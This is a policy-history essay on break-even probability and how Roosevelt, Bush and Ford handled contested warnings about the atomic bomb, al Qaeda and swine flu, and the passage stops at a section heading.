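# How heads of government have acted on contested expert warnings of rare catastrophe

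## The decision: small probabilities, large losses and experts who disagree

Experts sometimes warn heads of government that an unlikely disaster may happen. These warnings are often contested, meaning that other qualified experts dispute the disaster's probability, its severity or the remedy. Franklin Roosevelt received a contested warning in October 1939, in a letter from Albert Einstein about the possibility of uranium bombs. Gerald Ford received one about swine flu in 1976, and since 2023 several governments have received them about advanced AI.

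Most risks never reach the head of government. Engineers set the height of flood walls, and regulators approve medicines, under rules that already balance cost and safety. A contested warning usually fits no such rule. Its remedy costs several ministries money, and no official below the head of government can both choose between two camps of scientists and make the ministries pay. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, writes that US agencies commonly ignore extreme risks. The Supreme Court has in some circumstances let them round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, gave a corporate example in a talk covered in MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. A data scientist repeatedly told the credit agency Equifax that hackers could get in, but several people shared the responsibility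 for acting. A contested warning therefore tends either to be dropped inside a department or to reach the head of government, who rarely knows the subject and who, by postponing a decision, in effect chooses to do nothing.

### The break-even probability

That person does not need to know exactly how likely the disaster is. It is enough to know whether the probability lies above or below a certain level. Let C be the cost of a protective measure, L the loss the disaster would cause, and e the share of that loss the measure would avert. If the disaster has probability p, the measure saves p × e × L on average, and it is worth buying when this exceeds C. That happens when p is higher than

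p* = C / (e × L)

which is the break-even probability.

Suppose a government can spend 10 billion on a measure that would prevent half of a 1,000 billion loss. The measure saves 500 billion if the disaster happens, so it breaks even when the probability of disaster is 10/500, or 2 percent. At a probability of 5 percent it saves 25 billion on average, which is more than it costs, but at 1 percent it saves only 5 billion, and the government does better to keep the money.

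Suppose one group of experts puts the probability at 3 percent and another at 30. Both figures are above the break-even probability, p*, of 2 percent, so both groups should recommend the measure. If the estimates were 0.1 and 1 percent, neither group should recommend it. The leader has to decide whom to believe only when the estimates fall on opposite sides of p*, such as 1 and 5 percent. Disputes about severity or remedy change p* itself. If the measure would avert a tenth of the loss instead of half, p* rises from 2 to 10 percent, and a 5 percent risk no longer justifies the measure.

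Real estimates can be much further apart than that. NASA's managers told the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* that they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. A safety delay that broke even at 1 in 1,000 would have looked wasteful on the managers' figure and clearly justified on the engineers'. Price (2023) uses the case in *Big Bang, Low Bar* to argue that the bigger the potential damage, the lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. This follows from the formula, because p* falls as L grows, but Price's slogan leaves out C. A huge L is nearly enough to justify a cheap precaution, but for an expensive one that may not work, decision-makers still need to calculate p*.

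Regulators call this method breakeven analysis. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) draws on his three years running the White House office that reviews regulations. When agencies cannot price a rule's benefits, he recommends that they ask how large the benefits would have to be to justify the costs. He cites a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most assumptions, its costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million, so the transport department had to judge whether benefits it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of backing over their own children, made up the gap.

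The same method can count against precaution. John Mueller and Mark Stewart applied it to the extra security that the United States paid for after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The costs listed in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* total about $1.1 trillion for 2001 to 2011, including indirect costs such as passengers' time in airport queues. Privacy SOS reported their conclusion that officials would have had to thwart four major attacks every day to justify the spending. The result depends heavily on the size of attack they chose, a car bomb of the kind that failed in Times Square in 2010. If each attack were a thousand times as costly, stopping one or two a year would justify the spending.

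### The case for spending more

In a 2004 book, Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, applied cost-benefit reasoning to the largest disasters. His minimum estimate for the cost of human extinction was $600 trillion. With a loss that large, a $10 billion measure that eliminated the danger would break even if the probability of extinction were 1 in 60,000, and few precautions would fail the test.

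Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make a more modest argument that a finance ministry could check. They leave aside future generations and count only American lives. US agencies value a life by what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9 million to save one life among them. Shulman and Thornley propose a package of pandemic, nuclear and AI measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would cut the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by 0.1 percentage points. Such an event would kill at least five in nine Americans, so in a population of 330 million the package would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, that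 is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 percent a year for ten years, it is still worth $646 billion.

The case for the package depends on Shulman and Thornley's estimate that it would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The package pays for itself if the cut is at least about 0.06 points, or one chance in 1,600. They support their figure by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They acknowledge that a full defence would need more space. A sceptical minister could reasonably answer that one in ten thousand sounds just as plausible, and at that figure the package's costs would exceed its benefits.

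Their argument about ordinary pandemics is much stronger because the probability is based on historical frequency. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth up to $32 billion a year.

### Buying time

When the estimates fall on both sides of p*, a leader can sometimes avoid choosing between them through staged commitment, which means taking a cheap, reversible step first and deciding on the expensive one later, when more is known.

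If half the experts put the risk at 0.2 percent and half at 3 percent, and the leader has no reason to prefer either camp, the average is 1.6 percent. Buying the 10 billion measure now would then save an expected 8 billion, a net loss of 2 billion. But if a year of research costing 0.5 billion would reveal which camp is right, the government could wait and buy the measure only if the risk is 3 percent. In that case the measure would save an expected 15 billion, a net gain of 5 billion. Since there is a one in two chance of this, the average gain is 2.5 billion, or 2 billion after paying for the research. Staging the decision this way is better than either buying at once or doing nothing.

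Staging helps only if the research can settle the dispute and waiting does little harm. If delay cuts the share of the loss that the measure averts from half to 40 percent, the gain shrinks to half a billion. Below about 37 percent, it disappears. Staging can also disguise inaction, as Clarke and R.P. Eddy, who both served on the US National Security Council staff, complain in their 2017 book *Warnings*. According to Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, they warn against responses that turn a threat into a subject for further study or fall far short of the danger. A real first stage includes a commitment about what happens when the results come in.

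### Where the formula gives out

Some economists deny that p exists for events of this kind. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of, for instance, a European war. Phillips-Robins replies that a policymaker cannot avoid betting on the probability. A leader who turns down the 10 billion measure is acting as if the risk were below 2 percent, even if nobody has stated a probability. This shows that every decision implies a probability, but not that the implied number has any basis. The formula helps most when p* is a figure that people have some feel for, and nobody can tell 1 in 60,000 from 1 in 6 million for an event without precedent.

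The usual alternative is the precautionary principle. Under its strict form, governments should choose the option with the least bad worst case. Phillips-Robins rejects it because the worst case is often possible whichever option a government chooses. For example, research on novel pathogens might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that when extreme outcomes are common enough (statisticians call this a fat tail), the expected loss can become infinite under standard assumptions. Then p* falls to zero and the calculation justifies almost any sacrifice. Treating human extinction as the largest possible loss keeps the figure finite, but the result then depends on the value the analyst gives to extinction. An unsupported claim of catastrophe can also determine policy. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying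 the Earth, and with a large enough L, that suggestion alone would have justified closing them. Phillips-Robins proposes trusting a claim less as its stakes grow more fantastic, and asking for an argument in words that holds up without multiplying probability by loss.

C and L are also single totals, but the people who pay C are often not the people the measure protects. Sunstein doubts that adding up what each person would pay is the right way to value a policy meant to help a particular group, such as wheelchair users who need access to public buildings. L also depends on whose losses are counted. Shulman and Thornley count only Americans, and adding foreign lives would strengthen their case. A head of government has to defend such choices to voters, whatever the totals are.

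### Judging a decision afterwards

A leader can act or not, and the event can happen or not, which gives four outcomes.

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **The leader acts** | The measure limits the damage, or proves too weak | The measure worked, or the danger was never coming |
| **The leader does not act** | An inquiry finds the ignored warning | The warning was wrong, or the country was lucky |

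People argue most about the top right-hand cell. A false alarm is a warning that a leader acted on and whose event did not happen, but that doesn't show that acting was wrong. Someone who buys the 10 billion measure against a 5 percent risk has decided well and will still see no disaster at least nineteen times in twenty. Successful prevention also looks like a false alarm from outside. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows observed that if people listen to a warning they ward off the disaster, and the prophet ends up looking foolish. To tell success from a false alarm, one has to find places that faced the same threat and did little. That comparison is possible for the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, but not for a threat to the whole world at once.

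People who know how a decision turned out also tend to think the outcome was more foreseeable than it was, which distorts how they judge the decision. This tendency is called hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff wanted to test an idea from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. He recalls in *Hindsight bias* that she had traced how people came to blame Roosevelt and the naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

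*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of the 1975 paper) describes the experiment. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an obscure event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Each of the four other groups also read a last sentence giving one of the endings as what had really happened, so three of these groups read something false. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage. Those told no ending gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Being told that the Gurkhas won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 percent. In all 24 such comparisons across the events, students rated an ending as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 points on average.

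Fischhoff then told new students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. Being told the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 percentage points. In another study, people who had made predictions before Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union later remembered giving events they believed had happened higher probabilities than they actually had.

Attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. One failure, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other added the same question about depressive symptoms as Seda's study and may share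 its data. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites many later studies that found the bias in courts, clinics and safety engineering, so the failures cast more doubt on the size of the effect in short invented tasks than on its existence. Fischhoff also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, while helping them to reconstruct what they could see at the time might help. For the history of leaders' decisions, this means giving more weight to memos and minutes written before the outcome than to memoirs written after it.

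### Which warnings people remember

Writers also choose their cases with hindsight. In *Warnings*, Clarke and Eddy study experts they call Cassandras, after the prophetess of Greek myth whom nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that he and Eddy had noticed that inquiries after disasters almost always turned up an expert who had predicted them. They looked for people who had been right, drew lessons from seven of them, and then applied those lessons to seven living experts. The resulting list of warning signs, the "Cassandra coefficient", includes an unprecedented threat and a messenger with an off-putting personality.

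A sample that starts from disasters includes only warnings that came true, so it cannot show how many equally expert, equally data-driven outsiders were wrong. Suppose that 20 warnings in 1,000 come true and that all 20 come from such outsiders. If such outsiders also issue a quarter of the other 980 warnings, a leader who believes all of them will be right 20 times in 265. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor writes that thousands of people as competent as the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse warn about some company or other, and that he ignores most of them because he cannot tell which ones are prescient. When he used the coefficient to score the warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraud, one of the book's own cases, they came out as somewhat low priority.

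Studies of intelligence failure have the same problem. Burkett (2017), a historian at the CIA, reviewed two of them. Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn set the agency's successes aside as "nonevents" and never asked why the flaws they diagnosed had not caused failures in those cases too. Erik Dahl included successes, listing 227 plots and attacks against American targets that failed between 1987 and 2012.

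Learning when leaders should heed warnings also requires studying warnings that proved wrong. The cases below therefore include some that leaders rightly set aside, such as much of the advice Dwight Eisenhower received in 1957 in the Gaither Report, in which a panel raised the alarm about Soviet missiles.

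## How a warning reaches the head of government

Before a head of government can weigh a risk against its break-even probability, someone has to notice the danger, explain it in words a non-expert can use, get an appointment, and ask for a particular decision. One person seldom does all of this. In 1939, warning Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb took two physicists, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, and an economist, Alexander Sachs, and they only partly completed the last step.

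### Szilard, Einstein and Sachs

Early in 1939 the German scientists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann announced that they had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in the United States, feared a German bomb and first wanted to stop Belgium from selling Germany uranium from the Congo. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017), he and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, visited Einstein on Long Island that July because Einstein knew the Queen of Belgium. Einstein would not write to her, but he drafted a letter to the Belgian ambassador. Szilard then spoke to Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt. Sachs advised him to write to the president and promised to deliver the letter himself. Szilard reworked the draft and Einstein signed it.

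Einstein contributed his reputation more than his own research. In a 1945 letter, reproduced in *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997), he explained that he had acted on Szilard's judgement as well as his own, having known him for over twenty years.

Sachs believed that no scientist could persuade Roosevelt, so he presented the idea himself. He insisted on an appointment long enough to read the material aloud, because he thought public figures read so much that print no longer made any impression on them. War broke out in September, and he could not get an appointment until 11 October, ten weeks after the date on the letter. By then Szilard was considering another messenger. At the meeting Sachs gave his own summary instead of reading out the letter, starting with power stations and medicine and ending with bombs. Roosevelt replied that what Sachs wanted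 was "to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told his aide, General Edwin Watson, that this required action.

Einstein's letter was much more tentative. He thought it almost certain that physicists would soon achieve a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium, but he called a bomb "conceivable - though much less certain". He wrote that a bomb carried into a port by boat might destroy the whole port, but that it might well be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt choose somebody he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial role, to keep government departments informed, look for uranium ore and raise money for the laboratories from private donors. The Library of Congress (2020) calls this a "somewhat backhand" way of asking for funds. Einstein named no sum, no quantity of uranium and no date.

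### Six thousand dollars

Roosevelt did roughly what Einstein had suggested. He appointed an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one army officer and one naval officer. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, records that the committee first met on 21 October 1939, with Szilard, Wigner and Sachs present, and reported on 1 November. It recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide for experiments. The army and navy provided $6,000, which Briggs reported to the White House in February 1940. The committee did not meet again until 28 April. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes this as a cautious first step.

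Roosevelt's first step on uranium looked like a staged commitment, since it was cheap and easy to reverse. But nobody had settled which experimental result would justify a larger step, or when Roosevelt would reconsider the question. In March 1940 Einstein wrote that uranium research in Germany had spread to a second institute. In April he wrote that a new organisation with proper funds would work much faster than a loose arrangement of universities and government departments.

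The committee's caution had some scientific basis. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) began with the arguments that seemed to rule out a uranium bomb. In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs too many of these neutrons for the reaction to keep going. Mixing water into the uranium slows the neutrons and makes them more effective, but slowing them takes time, so the uranium would blow itself apart after releasing only a few times the energy needed to burst its container.

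Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, then considered the rare isotope uranium-235 in nearly pure form. Fast neutrons would split its nuclei, the reaction would grow about 25,000 times faster, and they estimated that a 600-gram ball of the metal would be enough to sustain it. So the doubters had been right about a bomb made from a large mass of ordinary uranium, the only kind Einstein's letter had given Roosevelt reason to imagine.

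### The MAUD report

Mark Oliphant, a physicist at Birmingham, passed the memorandum to Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence. Tizard arranged for a group of leading physicists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, to investigate. They met from April 1940 and finished in July 1941. They open their report, which the museum reprints as *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), by admitting that they had started "with more skepticism than belief".

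| | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | MAUD report, July 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism** | Chain reaction in a large mass of uranium | A gun fires together two pieces of uranium-235, each too small to explode alone |
| **Material** | No figure | About 25 lb (11 kg) |
| **Effect** | Might destroy a port | Equal to 1,800 tons of TNT |
| **Delivery** | By boat, perhaps too heavy for aircraft | By bomber |
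| **Cost** | No figure | About £5 million for a plant supplying three bombs a month |
| **Date** | "Immediate future" for the chain reaction, none for a bomb | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 |
| **Request** | A go-between, ore and private money | Highest priority, and a decision on expanding the work |

The committee acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale and that the critical size remained uncertain. Planning for a factory would have to start at once, but no really large spending would be needed until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant. The committee warned that any considerable delay would set back the weapon by the same amount.

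Several figures in the MAUD report were badly wrong, including its estimates of time and cost. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, and the whole programme cost about $2 billion. But other scientists could check and correct figures such as 11 kilograms of uranium-235 or £5 million, while Roosevelt could check only who had signed Einstein's letter.

### Two routes to Roosevelt

The British sent the committee's papers to Briggs and heard almost nothing back. Oliphant found out why when he visited Washington in 1941. Ptak (2008) quotes his recollection that Briggs had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his own committee. Briggs was acting as a gatekeeper, an official or outside confidant who decides which warnings and dissent the leader hears. Oliphant bypassed him and spoke to Ernest Lawrence, James Conant and Enrico Fermi, who all had influence in American science.

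Ptak treats Oliphant's visit as the turning point, but Briggs did not control the only route. F. G. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project*, shows that Conant and Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's military research, had received a draft in July from their own liaison office in London.

On 9 October 1941 Vannevar Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Bush went through the likely cost and duration and stressed how uncertain everything was. Roosevelt said he could find the money. He told Bush to move as fast as possible, to find out whether a bomb was feasible and at what price, and to come back for permission before starting production. The 1939 arrangement had set no such question or decision point.

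American scientists then checked the British work. A National Academy of Sciences (1941) committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reported on 6 November that fission bombs might dominate warfare within a few years. It estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million, while the British had estimated roughly $20 million for their plant. Vannevar Bush forwarded the report to Roosevelt on 27 November. Roosevelt returned it on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten note that said "OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe.

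More than the quality of the warning had changed since 1939. Britain had been at war for two years, and the American government now had an office for military research, whose head, Vannevar Bush, was carrying the message. Roosevelt's "OK" came after Pearl Harbor, and the Department of Energy's historians date the real urgency and the plentiful money to the months after the attack. But Roosevelt had authorised the fast research effort two months before it. Bush was already in post when Compton's committee reported in May and July 1941. The May report discussed a bomb without explaining how to make one, and the July report disappointed him. He went to the president only after he had the British mechanism and figures. That contrast, within one year and with the same messenger, is the best evidence that the warning's content mattered. Gosling also gives weight to the British scientists' standing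 with Conant, Bush and Roosevelt.

In London, the physicist Lord Cherwell, whose job was to keep Churchill informed, reported to him on the atomic bomb at the end of August. After much private lobbying, Churchill decided to go ahead before he received the committee's formal recommendations.

Germany never came close to building the bomb that Szilard feared. Einstein's warning was in that sense a false alarm, and he later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The MAUD scientists had argued that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would risk being without such a weapon.

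### Access without persuasion

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his warning to Churchill in person in London in May 1944, but the meeting went badly. Bohr was sure that the Soviet Union, which had known of the American atomic bomb project since 1942, would do all it could to catch up, and he wanted the Western allies to choose openness and international cooperation. *The Manhattan Project* records that Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea that September at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, with Churchill especially firm.

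Bohr was right about the Soviet Union and had access to Churchill himself, whereas Szilard had needed Sachs to reach Roosevelt. But Bohr was a notoriously indistinct speaker and made his own case. He was also asking Churchill to give up a secret that Churchill prized, while Sachs had asked Roosevelt for very little.

Szilard lost his access once the project became secret. In March 1945 Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again to introduce Szilard, but secrecy rules prevented Szilard from telling even Einstein what he wanted to say, and Roosevelt died before the letter reached him. That summer Szilard drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan. Neither President Harry Truman nor the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

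### Clarke's memorandum

Richard Clarke, who later wrote a book about disasters in which experts were ignored, was working in the White House when George W. Bush became president in January 2001. On 25 January, five days after the inauguration, he wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that the government "urgently" needed a review of al Qaeda by the Principals Committee, which brings together the cabinet members responsible for security. According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, Clarke wanted the principals to decide whether al Qaeda was a first-order threat or a modest worry that "chicken little" alarmists were exaggerating. He also wanted early decisions on covert aid to Uzbekistan and to the Northern Alliance, the Afghan faction fighting the Taliban, on new money for the CIA, and on a response to the bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole*, which had killed 17 sailors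 the previous October.

Rice's predecessor had let Clarke's counter-terrorism group report straight to the principals. Rice made it report through a committee of their deputies, as every other group normally did. The deputies first discussed his proposals on 7 March and then made them part of a wider review of Afghanistan and Pakistan. Rice defended the wider review by arguing that the United States could not have a working policy on al Qaeda without one on Afghanistan, or one on Afghanistan without one on Pakistan. Clarke thought the benefits of the review did not justify the time it took. The principals first discussed al Qaeda on 4 September. Timothy Roemer, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Rice that they had met 33 times in seven months on other subjects.

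Clarke and Rice also disagree about Clarke's access to Bush. In testimony that The Patriot Post compares, Rice says Clarke never asked to brief the president on counter-terrorism. Clarke says he did ask, and learned he would have to wait until the policy review was over.

The delay probably mattered less than this history suggests. *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified* (Elias 2005) reprints an exchange in which a commissioner asked Clarke whether there was the remotest chance that adopting his whole list in January would have prevented the attacks, and Clarke answered "No." Most of his proposals concerned Afghanistan, and one of the future hijackers had entered the United States a year earlier. Clarke's memorandum mentioned al Qaeda "sleeper cells" inside the country, but Rice noted that he had not recommended doing anything about them.

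### The brief of 6 August

Reports of a coming attack multiplied through the spring and summer. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defence, wondered whether Osama bin Laden was just testing American reactions, but the CIA director, George Tenet, found the reports convincing. Nearly all of them concerned possible attacks overseas. Bush asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States, and the CIA answered with an article in the President's Daily Brief, a set of six to eight short items on the day's main intelligence. Bush received the article, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", on 6 August. It was the brief's 36th item that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda and the first about an attack inside the country, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*.

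The analysts wrote that bin Laden had wanted to attack the United States since 1997 and that al Qaeda members had lived in or travelled to the country for years. They could not corroborate a 1998 report that he wanted to hijack an aircraft, but they wrote that the FBI had since seen suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings" and that somebody had recently been watching federal buildings in New York. They added that the FBI had about 70 investigations under way, and that the FBI and CIA were looking into a call in May about a group planning attacks with explosives.

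Two of the analysts saw the article as a chance to tell Bush that the threat of an attack at home was "both current and serious", but it contains no such sentence. The analysts gave no probability, proposed no measures and asked the president no questions. Bush told the Commission that he had read the article as historical and found the 70 investigations heartening. Neither Clarke's group nor the National Security Council met to discuss it. The Commission found no evidence that Bush and his senior advisers discussed a possible al Qaeda attack in the United States again before 11 September.

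Rice defended the administration under oath in April 2004 (National Security Archive, *Excerpts from April 8, 2004 Testimony of Dr. Condoleezza Rice*). She said the article was "not a warning" but old information that the CIA had assembled at the president's request, and that it gave no time, place or method. She added that the aviation authorities had already alerted airlines to possible hijackings and that the FBI was pursuing the suspects. Stronger cockpit doors would have helped, she said, but nobody could have fitted them in the three months of heightened threat. Richard Ben-Veniste, a commissioner, replied that the hijacking preparations and the FBI's investigations were current in August 2001.

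Rice was right that the item named no target, but this is a weaker excuse than it sounds, because the government acted on imprecise threats overseas that summer. In June, US Central Command put its troops in six countries on the highest alert, the Fifth Fleet left port in Bahrain and the embassy in Yemen closed. Those threats had somewhat clearer locations, but they did not come with a date and a method either. Clarke's deputy, Roger Cressey, told the Commission that agencies working abroad had a "playbook" for such threats, while the domestic agencies had none and nobody told them to write one. On 5 July, Clarke's group arranged a CIA briefing for several domestic agencies, but the officials who attended understood that they could not send warnings to their field offices.

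Rice told the commissioners that if she had needed to do something, she would have expected somebody to ask her. "We were not asked to do it," she said. Roemer asked why she had not been the one to ask. Others had also waited. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what it needed to do. Rice believed the FBI had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance, but the FBI could find no record of such an order. Bush said he would have acted if his advisers had told him of a cell in the country.

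A president who asked the FBI director what the 70 investigations had found might have learned nothing useful. The best argument for asking comes from events later that month. On 22 August, FBI analysts discovered that Khalid al-Mihdhar, an associate of a senior al Qaeda figure and later one of the hijackers, had entered the country in July. One of them asked the New York office to look for him but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days. Pressure from above might have changed that label. The connection is much easier to see now than it was then, though, and the Commission raises the point only as a question.

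When the principals finally met on 4 September, Clarke sent Rice a note asking them to imagine a day when hundreds of Americans lay dead and to consider what they would wish they had done. Rice took the note as a warning about bureaucratic inertia. With little discussion, the principals approved a draft directive to eliminate al Qaeda. Rice had told Bush that the strategy would take about three years.

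### Getting past the gatekeeper

Presidents need gatekeepers because they cannot read every warning. George W. Bush's daily briefs contained more than 40 items on bin Laden between his inauguration and 10 September 2001, and these were only a fraction of the reports that reached the CIA. People outside government can also act as gatekeepers. Alexander Sachs had no government post when he took Einstein's warning to Roosevelt, and in May 2026 phone calls stopped a US order on AI. Sometimes the leader is absent, as Boris Johnson was from Britain's first crisis meetings on Covid-19 in 2020.

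The MAUD report got through even though Briggs locked up his copy, because it had a second route through the London liaison office. Clarke tried to create a second route in February 2001, when he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a memorandum outside the White House's usual document system. It suggested a question for Cheney to ask the CIA about who had bombed the *Cole*. That summer a senior official at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center and a colleague considered resigning and taking their concerns to the public.

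## One recommendation or several: Ford and swine flu, Eisenhower and the Gaither Report

Even when a warning reaches the leader, the advice that comes with it can leave little to decide. Officials who give single-option advice present one recommendation to accept or refuse and leave out the disagreement behind it. Gerald Ford received such advice on swine flu in March 1976, and nine days after his staff first raised the subject with him, he announced that the government would vaccinate the whole country. The Gaither Report, which Dwight Eisenhower received in November 1957, gave a more frightening warning about Soviet missiles, but it ranked and priced its proposed measures in separate groups. His departments argued over the measures for ten weeks, partly in front of him. He pursued some and refused the most expensive.

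### The outbreak at Fort Dix

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, began falling ill. One of them refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The state's chief epidemiologist, Martin Goldfield, bet the senior army doctor that the fort had a flu epidemic, and the doctor sent in samples to settle the bet. Most of them contained that winter's ordinary strain, Victoria flu. But on 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that four of the soldiers, including the dead man, had swine flu.

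Scientists blamed a related virus for the pandemic of 1918, which had killed about 20 million people, 500,000 of them Americans. That virus had hardly circulated among people since the 1920s, so almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Many specialists also believed that pandemics came about every eleven years, and the last had begun in 1968. But the new virus seemed to be confined to Fort Dix, where investigators eventually counted 13 sick soldiers and estimated that up to 500 recruits had caught it. They searched the rest of New Jersey, other army camps and foreign countries and found no one else who had caught it from another person.

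Joseph Califano, the health secretary under Ford's successor, later asked Neustadt, a scholar of the presidency, and Fineberg, a physician, both at Harvard, how this outbreak had led to a national programme. Drawing on official files and interviews with the participants, they found in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that when CDC's outside vaccine advisers met on 10 March, most of them seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent. The advisers did not tell each other these figures. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it, but they never settled whether anyone should receive it.

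One adviser, Russell Alexander of the University of Washington, asked at what point the government would stop preparing to vaccinate everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. A *New York Times* reporter at the meeting recalled that nobody answered Alexander.

### Sencer's memorandum

Three days later the CDC's director, David Sencer, finished a nine-page memorandum. He addressed it to the health secretary, David Mathews, but wrote it for the president. It listed four options: doing nothing, a small federal role, a programme run entirely by government, and a programme that also used private doctors. Sencer recommended the last, which would cost $134 million, and Neustadt and Fineberg think he framed the other three for rejection. He wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu but gave no probability, and pointed out that the related virus had killed 450,000 Americans in 1918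 and 1919. He argued that the government had to decide at once because manufacturers had two weeks to secure the fertilised eggs in which they grow the vaccine.

The deadline set by the eggs, however, applied only to making the vaccine, and injections would not begin until the summer. Sencer still combined manufacture, planning and vaccination in one decision. His staff had considered storing the vaccine but rejected the idea, because immunity takes about two weeks to develop after vaccination and air travellers could spread the virus across the country while the clinics were getting started.

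Officials stated the risk more definitely as the warning moved up the government. On 15 March Mathews asked a health official, James Dickson, how probable a pandemic was, and Dickson answered "unknown". Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was reason enough to act. He later explained that no government could tell voters after a pandemic that it had judged the odds too low to bother. The same day he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". In five days, officials had gone from private odds of 2 to 20 percent to a "strong possibility" and then to a certainty, although nobody had discovered anything new about the virus.

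### A show of hands

Few people around Ford could have challenged this. The post of science adviser was vacant. The budget office's health staff suspected that CDC had exaggerated the danger, but they were on poor terms with the government's scientists, so they questioned the cost estimate instead. James Cavanaugh, the White House aide handling the matter, asked whether Ford could order the vaccine now and decide later how to use it. He dropped the idea when somebody at the health department told him that the virus would spread too fast. Another adviser called the memorandum "a gun to our head" and thought that somebody would leak it if Ford refused.

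On 22 March Ford's advisers warned him that he could not win politically, because he would look like an alarmist if no pandemic came and be accused of doing too little if one did. Nobody warned him about serious side effects, the manufacturers' legal liability or divisions among the experts. Ford asked to hear from scientists himself before deciding.

Cavanaugh drew up the guest list with the programme's sponsors. It included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had each developed a polio vaccine and disliked each other. Sabin already supported the plan, so Cavanaugh reasoned that Salk would expose any weakness in it. Cavanaugh had never heard of Alexander, and nobody suggested inviting him.

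At the meeting on 24 March, Ford went round the table asking for opinions. He called for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He asked for objections, and after a long silence he offered to speak privately with anyone who had doubts. He waited in the Oval Office, but nobody came. He then walked to the press room with Salk and Sabin and announced that he wanted enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

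Ford had followed the usual advice on leadership, yet he heard none of the doubts. Most of the guests who spoke to Neustadt and Fineberg thought he had already decided and had invited them for show. Sencer had telephoned one of them the night before to tell him when to speak. Another regretted not telling Ford that vaccination should wait until the threat was real. That evening CBS News, relying on sources at Sencer's own agency, reported that some doctors and officials privately thought the programme premature.

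### Lawsuits, paralysis and suspension

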